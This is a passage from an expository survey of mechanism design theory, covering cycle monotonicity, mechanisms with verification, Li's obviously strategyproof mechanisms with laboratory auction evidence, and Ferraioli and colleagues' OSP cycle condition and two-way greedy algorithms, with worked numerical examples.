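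These types don't form a convex set. For example, with three outcomes, the average of the value vectors (2, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 3) is (2.5, 1, 1.5), which isn't a possible type because it has three different values. Saks and Yu's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and an example by Mishra and Roy shows that weak monotonicity isn't sufficient for these types.

In terms of flights, their example works as follows. An airline assigns travellers to a morning, noon or evening flight, and its rule includes these three cases:

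| Flights the traveller can take | Value | Flight assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 4 | Evening |
| Morning or noon | 6 | Morning |
| Morning or noon | 3 | Noon |

The first traveller could get the morning flight by reporting the second type, so it must cost at least 4 more than the evening flight. The second and third travellers can both take either the morning or the noon flight, and would report whichever type paid less, so the two must cost the same. The noon flight must then also cost at least 4 more than the evening flight, but the third traveller will pay at most 3 more for it. The cycle through all three types has weight −4 + 0 + 3 = −1, although the three two-cycles have weights 2, 0 and 3.

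Mishra and Roy state the general condition in terms of such chains. A chain starts with an agent who gets nothing acceptable. The next type is one whose outcome she would accept, and each later type is one whose outcome the previous type would accept. Every type after the first must get an acceptable outcome and have a value at least as high as the first agent's. The example violates this condition because its chain starts at a value of 4 and reaches a value of 3.

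The type set determines how long a chain the designer has to check. Mishra and Roy call a type set rich if v can take any value in an interval starting at 0 and, for each such value and each outcome that some type accepts, there is a type with that value that accepts only that outcome. On rich sets, checking chains of two steps is enough, so a rule is implementable exactly when no cycle of two or three types is negative, however many outcomes there are.

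An implementable rule on these sets has a cutoff for each outcome, with at least one cutoff equal to zero. The cutoff for a set of outcomes is the lowest one in the set. An agent whose value is above the cutoff for her acceptable set gets an acceptable outcome with that cutoff. An agent whose value is below it gets an outcome she doesn't accept, whose cutoff must be zero. The airline's rule breaks this pattern because it puts the second traveller on the morning flight, which has a cutoff of 5, instead of the noon flight, which has a cutoff of 2. Putting her on the noon flight would remove the negative cycle.

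The single-minded bidders in Lehmann and colleagues' auctions don't form a rich set, because a bidder who accepts one bundle must also accept every bundle that contains it, so she can't accept the smaller bundle alone. But when each agent gets at most one object, Mishra and Roy use the cutoffs to find the seller's most profitable deterministic mechanism, extending Myerson's single-item auction.

### Several numbers, each low or high

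An agent can also have several private numbers with only two possible values each. In the apple and pear rule, for example, the agent might value each fruit at either 0 or 1. The rule then involves no lotteries, because she gets the apple exactly when she values the pear at 1 and the pear exactly when she values the apple at 0. All the two-cycles still have weight zero, but the same three types form a cycle of weight −1. If the agent had only one such number, comparing its two values would be a complete test.

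*Truthful mechanism design for multidimensional scheduling via cycle monotonicity* (Lavi and Swamy, 2009) studies a practical problem with types of this kind. A designer assigns jobs to machines and wants the last job to finish as early as possible. Each machine's type lists the time it needs for every job, and each entry is either low or high. A machine may therefore be fast at one job and slow at another, whereas in the problem Archer and Tardos had studied, each machine had only one private speed.

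For the general version, in which the times can be any numbers, Lavi and Swamy report that the known truthful mechanisms only guaranteed a finishing time within a factor proportional to the number of machines. They did much better when each job has only a low and a high time, by showing how to turn any algorithm that comes within a factor c of the best finishing time into a truthful mechanism that comes within 3c. The mechanism uses lotteries, and honesty is optimal on average over the lotteries' results. If all jobs have the same low time and the same high time, they have a mechanism without lotteries that comes within a factor of 2.

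The usual way to prove a mechanism truthful is to write down its payments and check that nobody gains by lying. Lavi and Swamy instead designed algorithms for which no cycle is negative, and relied on Rochet's theorem for the payments. They describe their paper as the first to use the cycle condition in this way. Pairwise tests would not have been enough for the proof, because the possible types are only the corners of a box, not its interior.

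### Lies that some types cannot tell

The last assumption to drop is that every type can report every other type. If a lie is impossible, its incentive constraint disappears, along with the corresponding edge in the graph. (The order in which a mechanism asks questions can also remove edges.) Computer scientists study limits on lying as *mechanisms with verification*, and Auletta and colleagues studied them for agents with one-number types. For example, a machine that claims to be faster than it is may finish late and be caught, while a fast machine can work slowly. An agent can therefore understate its value but not overstate it.

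If agents can only understate their types, every edge leads from a higher type to a lower one. There are then no cycles to check, so every rule on a finite set of types is implementable. This includes the rule that selects types 2 and 9 but not type 5, which no payments could implement earlier. The mechanism can now charge winners nothing and pay type 5 $5 for losing. Type 5 gets 5 whether she is honest or reports 2 and wins. Type 9 gets 9 if she is honest and no more if she reports either of the other types. Type 2 would gain by reporting 5, but she can't overstate her type.

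The same payments work for any rule with win-or-lose outcomes, even on an interval of types. Winners pay nothing, and each loser receives the value she reports. An honest agent then ends up with her value whether she wins or loses, and an agent who understates never ends up with more. These payments may be expensive for the designer, who has to compensate every loser for the full value of winning.

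Removing edges doesn't always allow more rules. Suppose the types are 2, 5 and 9, and each type can report only itself or its neighbours, which rules out lies between 2 and 9. The remaining two-cycles still require that 5 wins whenever 2 does and that 9 wins whenever 5 does, so the implementable rules are the same as before.

Kartik and Kleiner (2026), in *Convex Choice*, ask more generally when ruling out lies in which an agent claims to be a nearby type is enough to rule out all lies. Apart from complications with indifference, it is enough along every line segment of types exactly when, for any menu, the types that choose the same item form a convex set. This condition holds when an agent either wins or loses, because the types that buy at a given price are all those above it. Kartik and Kleiner also use this condition to extend Saks and Yu's theorem.

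The pairwise test is not sufficient when edges run in only one direction around a cycle. Suppose the types are 1, 2 and 3, the rule selects only type 1, and the only possible lies are from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. No two types can imitate each other, so there are no two-cycles to test. But type 1 would lose 1 in value by reporting 2, type 2 would lose nothing by reporting 3, and type 3 would gain 3 by reporting 1. The cycle has weight 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, so no payments make honest reporting optimal. The proof for the binary case doesn't apply because it needs edges in both directions.

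A designer could still get the outcome she wants in this example. Suppose a report of 2 wins for free, a report of 3 loses and receives a payment of 3, and a report of 1 loses and receives nothing. Type 1 can report 1 or 2, so she reports 2 and wins. Type 2 can report 2 and gain 2, or report 3 and gain 3, so she reports 3 and loses. Type 3 reports honestly and also loses. Only type 1 wins, although she has to lie to do so. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1986 that the revelation principle can fail in this way when an agent's true type limits what she can report. The principle still holds if any report that is possible after two successive lies is also possible directly. That isn't true here, because type 1 can report 2 and type 2 can report 3, but type 1 can't report 3. When that condition fails, a negative cycle proves that the outcome can't be achieved with honest reporting,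 but not that it can't be achieved at all.

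## A cycle condition for obviously strategyproof mechanisms, 2017 to 2019

A strategyproof mechanism gives every agent a reason to be honest, but agents may not see it. In a sealed second-price auction, bidding one's value is always best, yet people in laboratory experiments tend to bid above their value. They make fewer mistakes in an auction where the price rises until only one bidder is left, although choosing when to leave is essentially the same decision as choosing a bid. Kagel, Harstad and Levin reported this difference in 1987, but they had only two groups of bidders in each format.

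Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a definition that distinguishes the two auctions. It depends on what an agent knows each time she makes a choice, and so on the order of the mechanism's questions.

### Best cases and worst cases

Suppose an agent values an item at 5. In a sealed second-price auction, she may lose and get 0 if she bids 5, and she may win at a price of 1 and gain 4 if she bids 9. A bid of 5 would also have won at that price, but to see this she has to compare her two bids separately for each possible set of rival bids. Economists call this *contingent reasoning*, and many people find it hard.

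In an ascending auction, a bidder who values the item at 5 can decide when to leave without reasoning about what the others will bid. If she leaves when the price is 3, she gets 0. If she stays and plans to leave at 5, at worst she loses and gets 0. Once the price is above 5, leaving gives her 0 and staying can't give her more.

A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, wherever the agent could first depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* (OSP) if truthful behaviour is obviously dominant for every type of every agent. Every OSP mechanism is strategyproof, but some strategyproof mechanisms, such as the sealed second-price auction, are not OSP. The revelation principle fails for OSP mechanisms, because replacing an ascending auction with sealed reports keeps the outcomes and payments but loses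 the OSP property.

Li derived the definition from a model of an agent who can't reason contingently. She knows which results each of her actions might lead to, but not how the results of different actions correspond. She can't tell a second-price auction from one in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, because in both she either loses or wins at a price no higher than her own bid. But in the third-price auction, she can sometimes do better by bidding above her value. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every mechanism that such an agent could mistake for the real one.

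OSP mechanisms also protect against some kinds of collusion, because no group of agents can all gain by departing from the truth. The first member to depart can't gain because, at that point, her best result from departing is no better than her worst result from honesty.

Another of Li's theorems concerns Vickrey's worry that the seller in a second-price sealed-bid auction might plant a bid just below the highest one. A bidder who suspects this has a reason to bid less. In an ascending auction, the seller can still invent a rival, but the bidder should stay in until the price reaches her value. More generally, Li showed that a rule has an OSP mechanism exactly when a designer can carry it out by making each agent only promises that that agent could catch the designer breaking.

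### The laboratory evidence

Li tested the definition in August 2015 with 144 students at Ohio State University. They bid for money prizes in 36 groups of four, half the groups with sealed bids and half with an ascending clock. A bidder's value was the sum of an amount common to her group, between $10 and $110, and a private amount between $0 and $20. She knew only the total. Each group played ten rounds and saw the bids and profits after every round.

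The groups then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, to check whether the clock bidders had done better only because they had seen such auctions before. In this variant, the highest bidder wins only if she beats the next bid by a random amount of up to $3, and she then pays the next bid plus that amount. The table gives the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which measures how far bidding errors moved the price.

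| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Variant | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Variant | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

The average error in the early sealed auctions was twice what the winner of a standard auction could expect to earn with honest bidding, which was about $4. The clock brought the price within $2 of its honest level 31 percentage points more often in the standard auctions and 28 points more often in the variant.

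Li also tested a mechanism without payments, in which four players each receive one of four money prizes, in order of priority. When the players took turns picking a prize, 7 per cent of games ended differently from how they would have if everyone had played her best strategy. When they submitted ranked lists instead, 36 per cent did, even though ranking the prizes by dollar value is always best. In 2017 Li had 404 subjects play this game once for stakes twelve times as high, and the rates were 8 per cent with turns and 40 per cent with lists.

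People play better in these OSP mechanisms, but the auction results don't show that the OSP property is the cause. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, discusses a 2022 experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch that isolates the effects of the differences between Li's two auction formats. In one treatment, bidders submit sealed bids and then watch a rising clock carry them out. This auction is not OSP, because bidders commit before the clock starts, yet it removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed and ascending auctions. Letting people bid live removed another 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Showing them when their rivals left accounted for almost 40 per cent.

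Zhang argues that a clock draws attention to a simple comparison between leaving now and staying for one more step, although bidders may also learn from the feedback. On this evidence, the OSP property explains only a small part of the advantage of clock auctions. The experiment covered only auctions, so it doesn't explain the large effect that Li found with prizes.

The definition also does not always separate easy games from hard ones. In one of Zhang's examples, two players each pick a number and receive that number plus a large multiple of the other player's. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 10 and the multiple is 20. Picking 10 is plainly best, but it is not obviously dominant, because it yields only 10 if the other player picks 0, while picking 0 yields 200 if the other player picks 10. Conversely, if White has a winning strategy in chess, that strategy is obviously dominant, however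 hard it is to find. Li acknowledged this limitation, noting that every multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy.

### Questions that separate types

A designer who wants an OSP mechanism has to choose an allocation rule, payments and an order of questions. Ferraioli, Meier and colleagues (2018) extended the cycle method in *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms* so that the designer can again choose the payments last.

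They describe the order of the questions with an *implementation tree*. Each branching node is a question to one agent, and each branch is an answer that rules out some of her types. The next question may depend on all the answers so far. Each path ends at an outcome.

A question *separates* two of an agent's types, v and w, if both are still possible when she hears it and they call for different answers. When she answers, she doesn't know which of the others' remaining types are the true ones. Let b and b′ be any two sets of reports by the others that are still possible at that point. The mechanism is OSP if, for every such question,

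v·x(v, b) − p(v, b) ≥ v·x(w, b′) − p(w, b′).

On the left side of the inequality, the agent is honest and the others report b. On the right, she acts as type w and they report b′. The inequality must hold for every b and b′, so it compares her worst honest result with her best dishonest one. Strategyproofness requires it only when b = b′.

### The OSP graph

As before, moving the payments to one side turns each constraint into an edge. The *OSP graph* of an agent has one node for each full profile of reports, her own and everyone else's. It has an edge from (v, b) to (w, b′) if some question to her separates v from w while both profiles are still possible. The weight of this edge is

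v·(x(v, b) − x(w, b′)).

The auctioneer could begin by asking the agent with possible values 2, 5 and 9 for her exact value. She loses with a value of 5 if her rivals' values are 4 and 7, and she wins with a value of 2 if they are 0 and 1. The question separates 2 from 5 while both profiles are possible, so edges run between the two profiles in both directions. The edge from the profile with 5 to the profile with 2 weighs −5, and the edge back weighs 2. The cycle has weight −3, so no payments can make this version of the auction OSP.

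Reordering the questions so that the price rises from 0 in steps of 1 removes the negative cycle, because these two profiles then have no edge between them. Rivals with values of 0 and 1 leave early, and the agent wins before she faces a question that separates type 2 from type 5. She faces that question only if a rival is still bidding at a price of 2, and an agent of type 2 then leaves and loses, whatever her rivals' exact values are.

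Ferraioli and colleagues proved that when each agent has finitely many types, a given allocation rule and implementation tree have payments that make the mechanism obviously strategyproof (OSP) if and only if no agent's OSP graph has a negative cycle. They call this condition *OSP cycle monotonicity*.

One half of the proof, that a negative cycle rules out such payments, is the same as in Rochet's theorem.

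To prove the converse, Rochet used shortest paths to a base type. A path always exists because every other type can report the base type. In an OSP graph, there may be no path from one profile to another. For example, if the mechanism asks an agent nothing, her graph has no edges. Ferraioli and colleagues therefore add an extra node with an edge of weight 0 to every profile, as Eden and colleagues did for their auctions. If there are finitely many profiles and no negative cycle, each profile has a shortest path from this node, and the agent pays the negative of that path's length. These payments satisfy the OSP constraints because a shortest path is never longer than a detour through another profile, which is the same reason Rochet's payments work.

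OSP graphs are much larger than Rochet's type graphs. If ten agents have four types each, an agent has a separate four-node type graph for each of the 262,144 possible sets of reports by the others. The agent's OSP graph has all 1,048,576 profiles as nodes and adds edges between profiles in which the others' reports differ. These edges limit how much the price of winning can vary with the others' reports.

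### Choosing the rule or the order first

A designer can use the theorem to look for allocation rules that suit a given order of questions, or for an order that suits a given rule.

Two-edge cycles are the easiest to check. When an agent can only win or lose, such a cycle is negative if a lower type wins in one profile and a higher type loses in the other. So whenever a question separates a type v from a higher type w, either v must lose against all reports the other agents could still make, or w must win against all of them.

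We can use this condition to show that no order of questions works. Suppose the buyer who wants the cheapest route again faces link owners with costs of 1 or 3 (types −1 and −3), and there are two routes with two links each. Some owner must be the first to hear a question that separates her types, and at that point any costs are possible for the other three links. With a cost of 1, she loses if the other link on her route costs 3 and both links on the rival route cost 1. With a cost of 3, she wins if the other link on her route costs 1 and both rival links cost 3. The edge from the losing profile to the winning one weighs 1, and the edge back weighs −3, so the cycle has weight −2. The same argument applies whichever owner comes first.

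This problem does not arise when a direct link competes with a two-link route. The direct link always wins if it costs 1, and an owner on the two-link route always loses if her link costs 3, so any order of questions works.

Ferraioli and colleagues show that when a two-link route competes with a three-link route, an OSP mechanism can always find the cheapest route if and only if the high cost is at most twice the low cost. If the mechanism only has to be strategyproof, the buyer can find the cheapest route in all these cases, because choosing the cheapest route is a monotone rule and she can pay each owner on the route that owner's critical value.

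### Two-cycles are enough for three types

On the type graph, two-cycle monotonicity was enough for agents who win or lose. The proof paired each exit from a winning type with an entry from a losing type and used edges between those two types. An OSP graph may not have those edges. Ferraioli and colleagues still proved that two-cycles are enough if no agent has more than three types.

Let an agent's types be L < M < H. An exit goes from a profile in which she wins to one in which she loses, and the two-cycle condition requires her winning type to be higher than her losing type. An exit therefore starts at M or H and weighs at least M. An entry goes from a losing profile to a winning one, so it starts at L or M and weighs at least −M. A cycle has as many exits as entries, so its total weight can't be negative.

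The proof of this result in the 2018 version of the paper divides every cycle into four kinds of path. The shorter proof also produces the payments. Charging M for winning and nothing for losing satisfies every constraint, because each exit weighs at least M and each entry at least −M. An agent with possible values of 2, 5 and 9 could pay 5 whenever she wins. If she sometimes wins with a value of 2, the designer could also give her 3 whether she wins or loses, so that she never loses money by being honest.

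With at most three types per agent, a designer can therefore check an order of questions by comparing pairs of profiles. Ferraioli and colleagues used this to build mechanisms that ask some agents about their worst types and others about their best types, and that may switch between the two for the same agent. For set systems with three types per agent, they gave a method that decides whether any OSP mechanism always finds the best outcome, and constructs one if it exists.

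### A negative cycle with four types

With four types, 1, 2, 3 and 4, no single value M separates the starting points of exits from those of entries. An exit can start at 2 if it leads to 1, and an entry can start at 3 if it leads to 4.

Suppose the mechanism has asked questions that separate type 1, who loses, and type 4, who wins, from the two types in the middle. Against some reports by the others, type 2 wins. Against different reports, type 3 loses. The cycle 4, 2, 1, 3, 4 then has these weights:

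| Edge | Result at the start → at the end | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 → 2 | wins → wins | 0 |
| 2 → 1 | wins → loses | 2 |
| 1 → 3 | loses → loses | 0 |
| 3 → 4 | loses → wins | −3 |

The total is 2 − 3 = −1, so no payments make the mechanism OSP. Yet each of these edges forms a two-cycle of weight 0 or 1 with its reverse. For example, the edge from 2 to 1 has weight 2 and the edge from 1 to 2 has weight −1, so their two-cycle has weight 2 − 1 = 1.

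The profiles with types 2 and 3 have no edge between them, because no question to the agent separates 2 from 3 while both sets of reports by the others are still possible. If they were connected, they would form a two-cycle of weight 2 − 3 = −1, and the pairwise test would fail.

Types 2 and 4 both win and can imitate each other, so they must pay the same amount. The same is true of types 1 and 3, which both lose. But type 2 will accept winning only if it costs at most 2 more than losing, and type 3 will accept losing only if winning costs at least 3 more, so no payments satisfy both.

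### An auction that changes direction

Ferraioli and colleagues found this cycle in a single-item auction with three bidders. Agent 1's value is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each rival's value is 1, 2 or 4. The auctioneer asks agent 1 whether her value is 1, then asks agents 2 and 3 in turn, and removes anyone who says yes. If all three remain, the auctioneer repeats the round with the next value. As soon as only two are left, the auctioneer instead asks them whether their value is 4, then 3, and so on, asking agent 1 first at each value if she is still in. The first to say yes gets the item.

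This auction always sells to a bidder with the highest value. It also passes the pairwise test, because a bidder who says yes in the rising phase always loses, and one who says yes in the falling phase always wins. But these four profiles form the negative cycle:

| Agent 1's value | Agent 2's value | Agent 3's value | Result for agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | loses |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | wins |
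| 3 | 1 | 4 | loses |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | wins |

The auctioneer first asks agent 1 whether her value is 1. If she says no and agent 2 then drops out, the auctioneer asks agent 1 whether her value is 4. Agent 3 has not yet answered any questions, so her value could still be 1 or 4. If agent 1 says no, the auctioneer asks agent 3 whether her value is 4. If it is, agent 3 gets the item and the auction ends. Agent 1 therefore gets a question that distinguishes 2 from 3 only when agent 3's value is not 4, which rules out the profile in which agent 1 loses with a value of 3.

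Suppose the auctioneer tries charging winners their critical values, which depend on the rivals' values, and charges losers nothing. If the rivals' values are 1 and 1, agent 1 must be willing to win with a value of 2, so her price can be at most 2. If the rivals' values are 1 and 4, she must not want to win with a value of 3, so her price must be at least 3. These prices make the auction strategyproof. But when the auctioneer asks agent 1 about her value and it is 4, she doesn't know which price applies. If she answers honestly, she may pay 3 or more and gain at most 1. If she lies, she may still win later at a price of 2 or less and gain at least 2. Honesty is therefore no longer obviously best, and the negative cycle shows that no other payments would help.

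An ordinary ascending auction with the same bidders also sells to a bidder with the highest value, and it is OSP. Changing direction causes a problem when two middle types are still possible for the agent, one that may win and one that may lose. It would cause no problem if agent 1's value, like her rivals' values, could only be 1, 2 or 4. Li had already shown that, for win-or-lose outcomes and types that fill an interval, an OSP mechanism must essentially offer each agent a price that moves in one direction.

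## Obvious strategyproofness with two outcomes as a greedy algorithm, 2020 to 2025

When types are finite, an obviously strategyproof (OSP) mechanism must also move in one direction for each agent, with one harmless exception. Ferraioli and colleagues proved this from the cycle condition in *Two-way Greedy*, which they circulated in 2020, presented at a conference in 2021 and published in *ACM Transactions on Economics and Computation* in 2025. They showed that when each agent either wins or loses, an allocation rule has an OSP mechanism exactly when a certain kind of greedy algorithm can carry it out, one that accepts the best agents first, rejects the worst first, or does some of each.

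### Four profiles in every long negative cycle

The auction that changes direction had a negative cycle of four profiles, although none of its two-cycles was negative. Ferraioli and colleagues showed that every such cycle contains four profiles in which the agent's values are v₁ < v₂ < v₃ < v₄. She loses with v₁ and v₃, wins with v₂ and v₄, and no edge joins the profiles with v₂ and v₃. The cycle may also pass through other profiles.

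The proof relies on every cycle having as many exits as entries. The weight of an exit is the value at which it starts, and the weight of an entry is minus the value at which it starts. If every exit started at a value at least as high as every entry, the total weight could not be negative. A negative cycle therefore has an exit that starts at a lower value, v₂, than the value v₃ at which one of its entries starts.

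The exit leads to a losing profile, where the agent has some value v₁. Edges in an OSP graph come in pairs, one in each direction, so these two profiles form a two-cycle of weight v₂ − v₁. This weight is nonnegative, and the two values differ because a question separates them, so v₁ < v₂. The entry leads to a winning profile with some value v₄, and the same reasoning gives v₃ < v₄. An edge between the profiles with v₂ and v₃ would create a two-cycle of negative weight v₂ − v₃, so no such edge can exist.

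An agent with only three types can't have four different values, so she can have a negative long cycle only if she also has a negative two-cycle. This explains why Ferraioli and colleagues could rely on two-cycles in 2018, and why their mechanisms for three types could change direction freely.

### Which questions a mechanism can ask

When an agent is asked a question, some of her remaining types may be sure to win, and some may be sure to lose, whatever types the other agents have. Ferraioli and colleagues call a type *unclear* if it wins against some of the other agents' remaining types and loses against the rest.

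A question with many answers can be broken into yes-or-no questions without harming anyone's incentives, so we need to consider only questions that divide an agent's remaining types into two groups. In an OSP mechanism, every such question meets at least one of these conditions:

- One of the groups has a settled outcome, meaning that all its types are sure to win or all are sure to lose.
- At most one of the agent's remaining types is unclear, all lower types are sure to lose, and all higher types are sure to win. The agent is then *revealable*.

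To see why, suppose that neither group has a settled outcome, and take two remaining types v < w such that v can win and w can lose. If the question separates them, they form a two-cycle of weight v − w, which is negative. If they belong to the same group, the other group contains a profile in which the agent wins and one in which she loses. The cycle from v winning to the losing profile, to w losing, to the winning profile and back to v has weights v, 0, −w and 0, so it is also negative. Therefore, whenever a type can win, every higher type must be sure to win, so at most one type can be unclear.

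Suppose an agent's remaining values are 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, and the auctioneer asks whether her value is even. If 5 and 6 are both unclear, neither the even values nor the odd ones have a settled outcome, and no payments can make the mechanism OSP. If earlier answers have established that she loses up to 5 and wins from 6 upward, the question does no harm, because she can't gain by lying if the price is between 5 and 6.

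### In-queries and out-queries

An *in-query* asks an agent whether she has the best type still possible for her, and an *out-query* asks whether she has the worst. Unless she is revealable, an agent must be guaranteed to win if she says yes to an in-query and to lose if she says yes to an out-query. Ferraioli and colleagues proved that any OSP mechanism can be rebuilt from these two kinds of question, with the same outcomes and with payments that keep it OSP.

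Suppose an agent's value is a whole number from 1 to 5. A mechanism asks whether it is 1 or 3, and she is sure to lose if she says yes. Because the question separates 2 from 3, and an agent with value 3 can lose, an agent with value 2 must also be sure to lose. The mechanism can therefore ask three out-queries instead: is it 1, is it 2, is it 3? After a yes to 1 or 3, it continues as it would have after a yes to the original question. After a yes to 2, or a no to all three, it continues as it would have after a no.

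The new questions add edges to her graph because they separate types that the old question left together, such as 2 and 4. The new edge from 2 losing to 4 winning weighs −2, while the old path from 2 to 3 to 4 weighs 0 − 3 = −3. The new edge from 4 winning to 2 losing weighs 4, as does the old path through 3. The new edges between 1 and 3 weigh 0, as do the old paths through 2. If the new graph had a negative cycle, we could replace each new edge with an old path that weighs no more, so the old graph would also have a negative cycle.

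Sometimes it is less clear that a suitable path exists. If the old question had been whether the value was 1 or 2, the new edges would join 1 and 2, and a path of weight zero between them would require a losing profile among the types from 3 to 5. The four-profile theorem helps here because any new negative cycle would have to contain such a profile, the one with v₃.

An OSP mechanism built from these questions must ask each agent only in-queries or only out-queries until she is revealable, although it can use different kinds for different agents. Suppose instead that it asks an agent an out-query and later an in-query, and that she isn't yet revealable. At least two of her middle types are still unclear, so the lower one can win and the higher one can lose. Together with the lowest type, which loses, and the highest, which wins, they form the four-type negative cycle from the auction that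 changed direction. The same thing happens if the in-query comes first.

Conversely, every mechanism that follows these rules is OSP for some payments. Its two-cycles aren't negative, so a negative cycle would have to contain the four profiles of the theorem. The mechanism would have to separate v₁ from v₂ and v₄ from v₃ while keeping v₂ and v₃ together. Because each query is about the best or the worst type, this is possible only with an out-query about v₁ and an in-query about v₄. But the agent must be revealable by the time the direction changes, so v₂ can't win in one remaining profile while v₃ loses in another.

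The mechanism never needs more questions than the total number of types across all agents. For ten agents with four types each, this is at most 40 questions.

### Accepting the best or rejecting the worst

A mechanism that uses only in-queries runs a *forward greedy algorithm*, like the one Lehmann and colleagues used for auctions. The algorithm accepts agents in order of a priority that rises with their value, skipping any who no longer fit. The mechanism does this without collecting everyone's type. It asks the agent who could have the highest priority whether she has her best remaining type. If so, it accepts her immediately. Otherwise, it rules out that type and asks whoever could now have the highest priority.

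Priorities may change as accepted agents reveal their types. They can't depend on the types of agents who no longer fit, because the mechanism stops querying those agents before they reveal their types. Ferraioli and colleagues call these mechanisms *immediate-acceptance auctions*. They proved that such a mechanism is OSP for some payments exactly when its algorithm is forward greedy and each agent's priority rises with the agent's value.

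A *reverse greedy algorithm* starts with all the agents and rejects those with the worst types until one allowed solution remains. Its mechanism uses only out-queries and is called a *deferred-acceptance auction* because it accepts an agent only once every remaining allowed solution includes her. Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal had already shown in their work on radio spectrum auctions that these auctions are OSP. The simplest example is an ascending auction for a single item.

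The cheapest spanning tree can be found in either direction. Suppose a buyer wants to connect points A, B, C and D, each link has a different owner, and costs are whole numbers from 1 to 5:

| Link | Cost | Forward greedy | Reverse greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | accepts first | keeps |
| BC | 2 | accepts second | keeps |
| AC | 3 | can't use, because it would close a loop | rejects second |
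| CD | 4 | accepts third | keeps, because D has no other link left |
| BD | 5 | doesn't need | rejects first |

In the forward version, the buyer asks the owners whether their cost is 1 and accepts AB, then asks whether it is 2 and accepts BC. AC would now close a loop, so the buyer stops asking its owner. The owners of CD and BD both say no to 3. The owner of CD says yes to 4, and accepting CD completes the tree. In the reverse version, the buyer first asks whether anyone's cost is 5 and rejects BD. CD is now the only link to D, so the buyer must keep it and need not learn its exact cost. The remaining owners say no to 4, and the owner of AC says yes to 3, so the buyer rejects AC. Both versions select AB, BC and CD at a total cost of 7.

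Both directions always find the cheapest tree, and they also find an optimal solution for every *matroid*, a kind of set system that generalises spanning trees. For other problems, the direction can matter a lot. Suppose 101 people stand in a row, and the mechanism may match neighbours into pairs, as long as nobody belongs to two pairs. Each of the 100 possible pairs has its own agent. Every pair is worth about 1, but slightly more the further right it stands. Forward greedy accepts the rightmost pair, skips the next, accepts the one after that, and ends with 50 pairs. Reverse greedy rejects pairs from the left until no two of the remaining pairs overlap. This leaves only the rightmost pair, which is worth about a fiftieth of what forward greedy gets.

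### Algorithms that do both

A *two-way greedy algorithm* gives each agent an in-priority, which rises with her value, and an out-priority, which rises as her value falls. At each step, it finds the highest priority of either kind. It accepts the agent if this is an in-priority and some remaining solution includes her, and rejects her if it is an out-priority and some remaining solution excludes her. It may change direction for an agent only when she is revealable, and it must then consider all but at most one of her remaining types before considering another agent. This requirement loses no generality, because Ferraioli and colleagues show that any OSP mechanism can be rearranged to settle a revealable agent's type at once.

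An allocation rule has an OSP mechanism exactly when an algorithm of this kind carries it out. Monotonicity is enough for ordinary strategyproofness, however the designer computes the outcome, but OSP also depends on the method of computation.

Ferraioli and colleagues used a small example to show that going both ways can help. A buyer can use a direct link, x, or a route of two links, y and z. Each link costs 10, 22 or 36. The buyer can proceed as follows:

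1. Ask the owners of y and z whether their links cost 36. If either says yes, choose the direct link.
2. Ask the owner of x whether her link costs 10, and then whether it costs 22. If she says yes to either, choose the direct link.
3. The direct link must now cost 36. Ask the owners of y and z whether their links cost 10. If either says yes, choose the two-link route. Otherwise, choose the direct link.

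The owners of y and z get an out-query and then an in-query. Only the cost of 22 is unclear by then, so these owners are revealable and the change is harmless. The procedure fails to choose the cheapest route only when the direct link costs 22 and the others cost 10 each. The buyer then gets a route costing 22 instead of 20, or 1.1 times the lowest cost.

Neither a forward nor a reverse greedy algorithm does as well. A forward greedy algorithm might accept the owner of y or z at a cost of 10 while x might still cost 36. The other link on the route could also cost 36, so the buyer might choose a route costing 46 when one costing 36 was available. If the algorithm instead accepts x at every possible cost before accepting y or z, it might choose 36 when 20 was available. A reverse greedy algorithm must reject either x at 36 or one of y and z at 22 first. Rejecting x first could lead it to choose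 44 when 36 was available, and rejecting y or z first could lead it to choose 36 when 32 was available. The smallest of these cost ratios is 1.125, so combining the two directions gives an advantage of only about 2 per cent here.

The advantage is larger in an auction where one bidder competes with a pair and each bidder's value is 0, 1/√2 (about 0.71) or 1. A two-way algorithm can always choose the more valuable side. It accepts the pair if either member has a value of 1 or the single bidder has a value of 0. If neither holds, it accepts the pair only if both members have a value of 0.71. An algorithm that only accepts must eventually decide whether to accept the single bidder at 1 or a member of the pair at 0.71. Accepting the single bidder could yield 1 when the pair is worth 1.41, and accepting the pair could yield 0.71 when the single bidder is worth 1, so either mistake loses a factor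 of √2. Algorithms that only reject do no better.

These results depend on having only two outcomes. Ferraioli and Ventre (2023), in *On the Connection between Greedy Algorithms and Imperfect Rationality*, found that a third way of questioning agents becomes available when agents can win different amounts, rather than only win or lose.

### Why critical values fail for forward greedy

Lehmann and colleagues had made forward greedy algorithms strategyproof by charging each winner its critical value, but these payments generally don't make the same algorithms OSP. For example, suppose bidders for a single item have values of 2, 5 or 9. The auctioneer asks each bidder in turn whether her value is 9, then goes round again for 5, and then for 2. The first to say yes wins and pays the highest rival value. Honesty is the best strategy, but not obviously so, because a bidder with a value of 9 may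 pay 9 and gain nothing if she says yes, whereas if she says no, she might still win later at a price of 2 and gain 7.

The cycle condition guarantees that suitable payments exist, and with two outcomes we can find them directly. A bidder who wins at 9 and one who wins at 5 can imitate each other, so they must pay the same price P, and the payment for losing has to vary instead. Suppose a bidder refuses s, her next lower possible value is u, and another bidder then wins. The losing bidder should receive at most s − P, or a bidder with value s would rather refuse and lose. She should also receive at least u − P, or a bidder with value u would rather have falsely accepted s and won.

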